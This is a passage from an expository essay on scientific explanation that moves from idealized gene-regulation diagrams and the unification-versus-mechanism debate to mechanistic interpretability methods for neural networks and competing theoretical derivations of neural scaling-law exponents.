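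- The site on the DNA binds a complex of several molecules, not one.
- No particular complex makes a difference. Complexes keep coming loose, and others of the same type replace them, so it takes a whole series of bindings to switch on the gene.
- What does make a difference is the concentration of the transcription factor relative to that of a *repressor*, which keeps the gene off. Suppose the gene needs a ratio of three to one. The diagram looks the same at two to one, when the gene stays off.

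These distortions affect the relation that is meant to explain why the gene is active. Strevens's account can't justify them, because they don't mark anything as irrelevant. They also conflict with Craver's requirement that an explanation show how a mechanism actually works, not just how it might work.

Biologists already know about concentrations and still use the diagram, which counts against the reply that it is only a sketch they will replace as they learn more. Another reply is that the diagram only leaves details out, as Levy and Bechtel recommend. Love and Nathan answer that showing one molecule doing the job of a changing number of molecules misrepresents the process and does not just omit detail. They note that the caption of one such diagram contains the phrase "a transcription factor molecule". Their own solution is Weisberg's multiple-model idealization, in which biologists use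 the simple diagram because it applies to a great many genes, and a model with concentrations and chance when they need to know about a particular gene.

This describes the practice well but leaves open why the simple diagram explains anything, a question Rice's account can answer. The diagram correctly implies that deleting the binding site will stop the gene from responding to the transcription factor, and wrongly implies that removing one molecule will do the same. A biologist who knows which implication to believe understands something about the gene.

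### Consequences for unification and mechanism

Mechanists would most like Strevens to be right that idealizations never distort the causes that matter. The gene diagrams suggest that his account is too strict for much of biology. Mechanists can fall back on Potochnik's position or Rice's, but either one requires a concession. Potochnik keeps causes at the centre but gives up the idea that a mechanism has one best description. Rice requires only true information about what would happen if conditions were different, and he allows that some of the dependence isn't causal. He also appeals to patterns that very different systems share, which brings him close to the local kind of unification that Malik found in minimal models.

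Elgin seems to be a natural ally of the unificationists, because she judges an idealization by whether it belongs to a network of mutually supporting commitments, somewhat as Kitcher judges a derivation by whether it belongs to the explanatory store. Potochnik objects that idealized models regularly contradict each other, so no such network exists, and she denies that science produces a unified explanatory store. Her objection is a bigger problem for Kitcher than for Elgin, because he assumes that the statements a community accepts are consistent. His store can't take premises from both the liquid-drop model and the shell model of the nucleus, since the two contradict each other.

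The views of de Regt, Sullivan, Khalifa and Lawler are neutral between unification and causal mechanism. A theory can be intelligible because it describes causes or because it unifies many phenomena, and the truths that people extract from a false model can be of either kind. Kitcher could therefore borrow from Sullivan and Khalifa, and for drift this works very well. A pattern that includes the true population size covers both Buri's flies and the population of 5,000, while the infinite model covers only the large population. The more accurate pattern is more unifying by Kitcher's own criteria, and biologists can still use infinity as a shortcut. For the nucleus, he would need a single pattern that yields both the splitting of uranium and the special stability at 82 neutrons from premises that physicists accept as true. Until physicists have such a pattern that they can use for heavy nuclei,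 his account implies that two of their most useful models explain nothing.

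## Explaining learned models by their internal mechanisms

Researchers who study a learned model can set any weight or activation to any value and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Physicists can't do the equivalent with a uranium nucleus, by fixing the position of one neutron and watching what changes. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to use this control over a network's weights and activations to work out how it produces its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is stricter and requires the field's explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

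A *model-level* explanation concerns only the network. A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called *tokens*, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that picks a token, adds it to the text, runs the network again, and may also search the web. Reading the reasoning that a chatbot writes before it answers is therefore a different kind of study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this restriction is limiting, because people mostly deal with whole systems.

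An *ontic* explanation refers to things that exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it" describes a chain of causes, but it isn't ontic because there is no aether. A model's weights and activations clearly exist. It is less certain that *features* do. These are patterns of activation that stand for something, such as the text being in French. Researchers have to postulate them, much as physicists once postulated particles they couldn't see.

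*Causal-mechanistic* explanations go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast them with correlations, with purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) and with general laws (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated). Their definition of mechanistic interpretability therefore sides with Salmon against Kitcher. Showing that a thousand networks obey one simple law would explain something by Kitcher's standards, but it would not count as mechanistic interpretability.

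An explanation is *falsifiable*, in the usual sense, if it makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict, such as what the output will be if a certain activation changes.

These four conditions don't rule out useless explanations, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input meets all four. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the "straightforward explanation" and note that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They reject it because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They think a good explanation must also compress, a requirement they base on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding.

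A proposed mechanism must also be *explanatorily faithful*, meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, because two programs can produce the same output through different steps. For example, one program might calculate 6 × 7 by adding six sevens, while another looks up the answer in a table.

### Swapping activations

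The standard experiment replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. Suppose a language model reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". To find out which components of the network are responsible for this answer, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the network on this sentence and record its output.
2. Run it on a second sentence, in which Juana gives the mango away and the answer is "Kristi". Record all the activations.
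3. Run the first sentence again, but overwrite the activations of one component with its activations from the second run.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards "Kristi".

If the network first gives "Juana" a probability of 80 percent, and the swap lowers this to 20 percent, the component carries information about who gave the mango to whom. The second sentence should differ from the first only in who gave the mango to whom. If the fruit differed too, the researcher couldn't tell which difference had changed the output.

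A researcher who changes only a component's activations comes about as close to Woodward's ideal intervention as any science gets. Setting the activations to zero is cruder, because if the component never outputs zero in normal use, later layers receive input unlike any they received in training.

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues used swaps of this kind to find a circuit for such sentences in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. When they disabled the heads that copied the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little before did much of the copying instead. As with Craver's two kinds of channel, a swap that changes nothing doesn't prove that a component has no role.

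### Causal abstraction

Swaps show that a component matters, but to claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers need a definition of what that means. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides one that builds on Woodward's interventionism. In this paper, a *causal model* M is a set of variables, together with a function for each variable that gives its value from the values of the others. Solve(M) is the assignment of values that satisfies all these functions. An intervention I replaces some of the functions, for example by fixing a variable at 9, and M_I is the resulting model.

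Now let M be the network and M* the algorithm. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an *exact transformation* of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

If we intervene on the network, let it run and translate its final state, we must get the same result as when we translate the intervention and run the algorithm. In a *causal abstraction*, the algorithm also has less detail than the network, because each algorithm variable stands for a group of network variables.

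A tiny network shows how this works. It takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*, and has two neurons:

*h*₁ = *x* + *y* + *z*, *h*₂ = *x* + *y* − *z*

The network's output is *h*₁. The proposed algorithm first computes *s* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *s* + *z*. Neither neuron holds *s*, but their average, (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2, equals it. Half their difference, (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2, equals *z*.

On the input (1, 2, 3), *h*₁ is 6, *h*₂ is 0, and *s* is 3. On (4, 5, 6), *h*₁ is 15, *h*₂ is 3, and *s* is 9. If the algorithm runs on the first input but with *s* from the second, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we keep *z* at 3 and set *s* to 9, which means setting *h*₁ to 12 and *h*₂ to 6. The network then also outputs 12. If we had swapped only the first neuron, the output would have been 15, and we might have concluded that the network doesn't use *s*.

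Researchers try many such swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps in which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

The definition also helps with the objection that interventions on a whole mechanism are "fat-handed". Changing *s* changes both neurons at once, which would be a problem if *s* were a separate cause alongside them. Under the definition, though, an intervention on *s* is a coordinated change to the neurons, and the equation specifies when that change has the effect the algorithm assigns to *s*. But the equation takes the translation τ as given, so whether it can be satisfied depends on which translations a researcher may use.

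### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known case of researchers recovering a whole algorithm from a trained network comes from *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues. They trained a small *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 50 + 80 = 130 becomes 17. The training data covered 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but failed on the others. Thousands of training steps later, it began to answer those correctly too, a delayed improvement known as *grokking*.

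Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Turn *a* into cos *wa* and sin *wa*, and do the same for *b*.
2. Combine them with the identity cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and with the matching identity for the sine.
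3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), added up over several frequencies.

The score is highest when *a* + *b* − *c* is zero or a multiple of 113, because every cosine is then 1. The network they studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer to 50 + 80, which is 17, scores 5, while 18 scores about −2.

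A single frequency would barely distinguish some answers. With frequency 14 alone, 25 would score 0.998 and 17 would score 1, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full lap of 113. With all five frequencies, 25 scores 1.4 and 17 scores 5.

Several results supported this explanation. A formula of this form accounted for about 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this explanation as an example of one that is faithful to the network's steps as well as its output.

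Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small changes to the network's design can lead training to a different algorithm. A "pizza" network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, in a direction that depends on *a* + *b*, but its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. When the two points are nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, so the frequency *w* contributes little to the answer. Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart because the scores in a network that adds angles don't depend on *a* − *b*. Some networks combined several such procedures. A correct explanation of one network may therefore be false of another that gives the same answers.

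The other revision filled a gap in the original account. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the network's middle layer produces products such as cos *wa* cos *wb*, but not how it does so with neurons that can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained how neurons of this kind produce the trigonometric terms in a pizza network. Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the total approximates an integral with the right trigonometric form. If an explanation may have no gaps, the original account was incomplete, even though it predicted nearly everything the network did.

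### From Dallas to Austin

Large language models are much harder to explain, partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for explaining them in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The researchers first trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate part of the model's computation. This network is related to the sparse autoencoder and uses up to 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then labeled many of these features based on the texts that activate them.

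For a particular prompt, the method produces an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. To make these contributions add up exactly, the researchers keep the weight each attention head gives to each token the same as in the original model, and add error nodes to make up any difference between the imitation and the original. They then prune the graph and group similar features together.

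In one example, the model had to complete a prompt with the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of some capital city. Together, the Texas features and these capital-city features promote "Austin". A weaker route also leads from Dallas to "Austin" without passing through Texas.

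The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested whether it also holds for the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". With Byzantine Empire features it answered "Constantinople", although these had to be activated more strongly. If the model had stored "Dallas, Austin" as a pair, replacing the Texas features should not have changed its answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

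This is far from a general account, by Anthropic's own figures. Each error node is an unexplained gap in the causal chain. Without these nodes, the largest imitation of an 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. Understanding one graph could take a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

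Because the method takes the attention pattern as given, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence but not why an attention head attended to Dallas. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2025, addressed part of this problem by breaking down a head's attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

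### Many explanations of one gate

The swap from Texas to California shows that one explanation passes a test, but a rival explanation might pass it too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation *identifiable*, a term borrowed from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the criteria for a good explanation.

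Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One is "A or B, but not both", which uses an OR gate and an AND gate, and another is "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the OR and AND gates in the first method both output 1, while the gates for "A without B" and "B without A" in the second both output 0. At most one of these methods would usually count as the way a given machine works.

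Méloux and colleagues tested two research strategies. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They searched every possible part of the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logic gates so that the labels fitted the activations and each other.

One neuron could have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5.

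The second strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it by swapping activations between runs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

| Hidden layer size | Circuit first, median number of explanations | Algorithm first, median number of explanations |
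|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 38 | 8 |
| 5 neurons | 910,000 | 3,700 |

When they repeated the experiment with other logic gates and network sizes, larger networks typically had far more explanations. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match for an algorithm. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off at about four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

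The circuit counts are less alarming than they seem, because a part that computes XOR when isolated from the rest of the network may not produce the answer when the whole network runs. Many of the 85 circuits may be spare capacity, and checking only their outputs can't distinguish them from the circuits the network uses. This argument doesn't apply to the 159 matches, because those had to pass causal tests inside the complete network.

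Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and an extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. They are more hopeful about stricter versions of causal abstraction, which would have to account for all the network's states, including those of the parts an explanation leaves out. Another response is to stop asking for uniqueness and accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. They admit that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears with size should show why.

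Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique true explanation. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend the truth of successful scientific theories. On their version, if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer and survives interventions, it would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. This gives some reason to trust an explanation that has no known rivals. But in the XOR network, many incompatible explanations pass these tests equally well. They can't all be true, so passing the tests doesn't establish that an explanation is true. Finding the right one, if there is one, would take further tests.

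### When the translation does the work

In the tiny network with two neurons, the translation was only an average. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated. The definition of causal abstraction allows this. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

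- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At each layer, some set of activations leads to any output one might want.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The proof covers swaps that use values arising from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally make. Because a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough translation can compute from them whatever the algorithm would have computed. Because any output is reachable, the reverse translation can then pick activations that make the later layers produce the output the algorithm requires. The calculation therefore happens in the translation, and the network only passes on the result.

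Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice, using the Pythia family of language models and the task about who gave what to whom. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. To translate between the model and the algorithm, they used a second neural network of up to eight layers. They reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on held-out test examples, even for models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't be carrying out this algorithm in any useful sense.

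In practice, an algorithm can still fail to match a network. In another experiment, they used a small network that compares pairs of inputs, and one of the algorithms they tried never got much above 50 percent. They suspect their translation was too small for it. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anybody can learn it from limited data or that a learned one will work for new inputs.

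An obvious remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as averages and rotations. These tracked what the models had learned much better. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, linear translations approached perfect accuracy only after the model had learned the task. But the restriction amounts to assuming that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. The restriction also affects where a variable seems to be. In the network that compares pairs, certain variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first when using linear translations, but this difference disappeared with more complicated ones.

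A researcher can make a random network look like an algorithm by inventing the right translation between them. This is a new form of Kitcher's problem with contrived predicates. The natural remedy seems to be a penalty on long translations, which would count against using an eight-layer network to translate another network, but researchers would then need a rule for trading simplicity against accuracy. They looked for one in an earlier debate about *probes*, small networks trained to read information out of activations, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never agreed on one. Kitcher had no formula for his trade-offs either. An account meant to describe only causes therefore also needs a standard of simplicity, which the unificationists were trying to supply.

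### The Donkey Kong transistor

One way to judge a method is to try it on a system whose workings are already known. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience's methods this way in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, as it ran the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and then analyzed it as if it were a brain.

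In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two games. The chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors belong to simple devices, such as circuits that add binary digits, and some transistors seemed specific to Donkey Kong only because that game needed a device that the others didn't use at that point.

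Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the screen, and found some with patterns like those that neuroscientists report for nerve cells. These patterns revealed little about how the chip processes information. With their methods, they found real structure in the chip but not the organization that an engineer would describe.

Disabling one of those transistors does stop Donkey Kong, so the transistor is a cause by Woodward's definition, and the intervention isn't misleading. The mistake would be to infer what the transistor does from the behaviour that stops. Two methods improve on destroying a part. Swapping activations between two carefully matched inputs answers a more specific question, and causal abstraction requires a hypothesis about the whole computation. But a feature is labelled "Texas" largely because of the inputs that activate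 it, and the transistors tuned to brightness would have been labelled the same way. The experiment in which the model answered "Sacramento" is stronger evidence of what the feature does than its label is.

Researchers can also run this kind of check on neural networks. Tracr, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test whether a method recovers the program. Failing this test is stronger evidence against a method than passing is in its favor, because networks built this way are tidier than trained ones.

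### How many ways to divide a network

All of these methods divide a network into parts. Méloux and colleagues say this assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain the network's behaviour and that a small part of the network carries out that algorithm. They cite experiments in which researchers deleted many of a network's connections without much loss of performance. But a network that works without certain connections may still use them when it has them. Simon's parable of the watchmakers also gives little support for dividing a network into parts, because training adjusts all the weights at once instead of assembling the network piece by piece.

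The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook compare mechanistic interpretability with the life sciences in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024). According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), Kästner and Crook think the field ultimately seeks mechanistic explanations in the new mechanists' sense. In their view, this requires a coordinated programme in which researchers combine many kinds of experiment and revise their hypotheses as they go, and separate explanations of single outputs are not enough.

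Williams and colleagues accept the comparison with biology and use it to question what they call the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". Researchers often write as if each network had one correct set of parts. When they train a sparse autoencoder with more features, for example, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and many researchers treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Biologists, by contrast, can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single activity when they study a brain region and as the work of many ion channels when they study the cell, without regarding either level as the true one. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

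The pluralist view seems right about features that split. A feature for "cities" and a set of features for particular cities can both be real, and someone who wants to predict how a model handles Dallas will need the finer ones. But this view doesn't resolve the XOR case. Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and the level of description fixed, so the OR gate and the AND gate are competing claims about what the same neuron computes in the same circuit. A pluralist can reply that the neuron has three levels of activation, which the two labels summarize differently. That may be the best answer, but it means that neither label is the algorithm the network carries out, and that the remaining mechanism is the one in the weights, which can be found without an interpretation.

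## Explaining learned models by regularities they share

Even a complete account of one network's circuits, with no rival accounts, wouldn't explain why another network with a different design and different training text improves at almost the same rate as it grows. A unificationist wants one pattern that covers both networks and is stringent enough to yield many conclusions without anyone choosing new numbers for each network. An interventionist will also ask what would change if researchers altered the data, network size or training method.

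There are two main families of regularity to test in this way. *Scaling laws* relate a model's errors to its size and its training data. The second family concerns how similar separately trained networks are in the way they represent the same inputs.

### Scaling laws

The *loss* of a language model measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

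*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights, or parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because the text is finite. The exponents α and β determine how fast these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow, and the coefficients *A* and *B* set their scale.

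Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had distorted the published values further. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075, or about 1.97, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Doubling the training text would lower the last term to 0.058 and the loss to about 1.96.

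So the formula answers questions about interventions on *N* and *D*, which researchers can choose. It does much worse on stringency, because it has five constants and the only instruction for filling them in is to use whatever values fit the data. The corrections also changed the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's group used.

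Even a careful fit may not determine the constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extrapolated far beyond the data, their estimates of the computation a model needs to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. The estimates differed partly because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of about 75.

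The form of the law is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a formula in which size and data interact. The two formulas fit one family of models almost equally well, accounting for 99.5 and 99.8 percent of the variance, but the second formula's errors are about a third as large when both are extrapolated to larger models.

Scaling laws are in a position similar to that of Kepler's law of planetary periods before Newton derived it and identified its constant. A theory that did the same for scaling laws would derive their exponents from something researchers can measure separately.

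### Dimensions and skills

One early proposal, by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan in 2020, derives the exponent from the dimension of the data. Two numbers are enough to locate a point on a crumpled sheet of paper, even though the sheet occupies three-dimensional space. Real data may similarly lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Suppose a network divides this surface into small cells and approximates the function it is learning as linear within each. If the surface has *d* dimensions, halving the width of every cell requires 2^*d* times as many cells and reduces the error to a quarter, and so the squared error to a sixteenth. If the number of cells is proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, the loss falls as *N*^(−4/*d*).

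Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this relation in small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could vary *d* themselves. The relation is harder to check for language. The corrected Chinchilla exponent requires a dimension of about 11.5, whereas an earlier fit by Kaplan's group, with an exponent of 0.076, requires about 53. Unless somebody measures the dimension of text independently and reliably, *d* only restates the fitted exponent.

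Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start instead from discrete skills, which they call *quanta*. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let the *k*-th most common skill be needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(*a*+1).
2. A network that has learned the first *n* skills still lacks the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to 1/*n*^*a*. Its excess loss is proportional to this.
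3. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to *N*, so α = *a*.
4. If text is scarce, a network can learn only skills that appear often enough in it. Then *n* grows as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), so β = *a*/(*a* + 1).

A single number now fixes both exponents, so the pattern is much more restrictive than the formula alone. It also explains how smooth curves can coexist with sudden gains in individual skills, because each skill arrives all at once while the total over many skills changes gradually. But the prediction doesn't fit the corrected constants. An α of 0.348 implies a β of 0.258, which is fairly close to Hoffmann's original value of 0.285 but not to the corrected value of 0.366 (standard error 0.02).

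In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud and some of the same collaborators report that the quanta model predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. They offer a "domino" model in which learning one skill begins when another is complete. The number of learned skills then grows in proportion to training time, and the two exponents are equal, which is closer to published results. They don't claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

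The direct evidence for quanta in language models is also tentative. Michaud and colleagues sorted a model's behaviour into skills using its gradients, which show how each token would change its weights. The frequencies of these skills roughly followed a power law with the right exponent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify quanta only after training, that the quanta they find often don't match any recognizable skill, and that the theory treats skills as independent when some plainly build on others.

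Experiments that vary the data support the step from frequencies to exponents. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives essentially the same formula for β and compares it with measurements for five frequency distributions. The predictions range from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measurements from 0.240 to 0.550, and the average error is about 0.015. All five measurements are slightly above the prediction, so the formula seems to leave something out. These results show that the exponent depends on the frequencies when the frequencies are known. They don't show that natural language consists of skills with such frequencies.

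### Predicting the exponent from the text

By Zipf's law, the *n*-th most common word in a natural language appears with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*n*. Łukasz Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law for prediction from this law through a chain of theorems. The theorems show why a power law might appear whatever a neural network's design, but they don't predict the observed exponents.

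Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, do predict one, for the case where only the amount of text limits the model. They measure two properties of a collection of text. The correlation between two tokens *n* places apart weakens as *n*^(−*b*). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous *n*, falls towards its minimum as *n*^(−*g*). With *D* tokens of text, random noise in the measured correlations is about 1/√*D*, so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which *n*^(−*b*) equals 1/√*D*. This distance is *D*^(1/2*b*). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss is *n*^(−*g*) evaluated there, so the exponent is

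β = *g* / 2*b*

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by a language model, *g* is 0.325 and *b* is 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. With that exponent, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and divides the excess loss by about 1.5. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses fell at rates consistent with both predictions.

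This is the kind of derivation that the bare formula lacks, since nobody adjusts a constant to make the loss curve fit. It isn't entirely independent of neural networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated *g* from the losses of well-trained models. But several model designs, including one that isn't a transformer, gave about the same value, so *g* seems to be a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the usable context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens. Large commercial models can take in more than 100,000, and nobody has shown that the same formula holds at that length.

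### Crowded features

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, attributes scaling to a network having too few activations to represent each feature separately. The paper studies a toy network whose *width* *m* is the number of activations it has for representing an input. The network can represent more than *m* features by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular, which is called *superposition*. The features then interfere with one another. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference. When the network represents all the features this way, the loss falls as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. If it instead drops the rarer features, the loss depends on how common those features are, much as in the quanta model.

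*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for real language models, slightly below 1. The paper notes that its interference measurements cover only the last stage of the model, which turns activations into token scores. These measurements don't identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the change in interference predicts the change in loss.

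Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this result with two others. Transformers turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which they argue makes the loss fall as the cube root of training time once the model's predictions become confident. They also argue that successive layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. The variance of an average of *ℓ* independent errors is proportional to 1/*ℓ*, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to depth. With *τ* for training time, the formula is

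*L* = *c*₁/*τ*^(1/3) + *c*₂/*m* + *c*₃/*ℓ* + *L*₀

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to *m*²*ℓ*. Doubling both width and depth therefore multiplies the parameters by eight and halves both error terms, which makes α equal to 1/3. If a model trains on each token only once, training time and data grow together, so β is also 1/3. The corrected Chinchilla values, 0.348 and 0.366, are both within two standard errors of 1/3.

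The proposal is extremely stringent about exponents because it fixes all of them, but it is less stringent about everything else because the coefficients must still be fitted for each family of models. There is also less evidence for the width and depth terms than for the time term. In the Pythia family, Liu and Gore estimate three constants from the final losses of six models, although data from other families agree. They describe the hypothesis as plausible but not yet fully verified.

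### Two experiments that would separate the theories

If researchers trained the same network on text whose long-range correlations fade faster, Cagnetta and colleagues would expect a smaller exponent, while Liu and Gore would expect the exponent to stay at 1/3 and only the coefficients to change. The comparison of stories with Wikipedia is a weak version of this experiment because the predicted exponents, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, differ by little more than the uncertainty.

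Neither number is close to 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. On their account, the exponent depends on the data while a model's predictions are still vague and is fixed once they are confident. This would reconcile the numbers, and researchers can test it by measuring how confident a model's predictions are when the slope changes. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work by Maissam Barkeshli and others in which power laws appear even in networks that learn from random walks on graphs, with no explicit power law in the data. So a power law in the data can't be necessary for scaling in general, though it may still determine the exponent for language.

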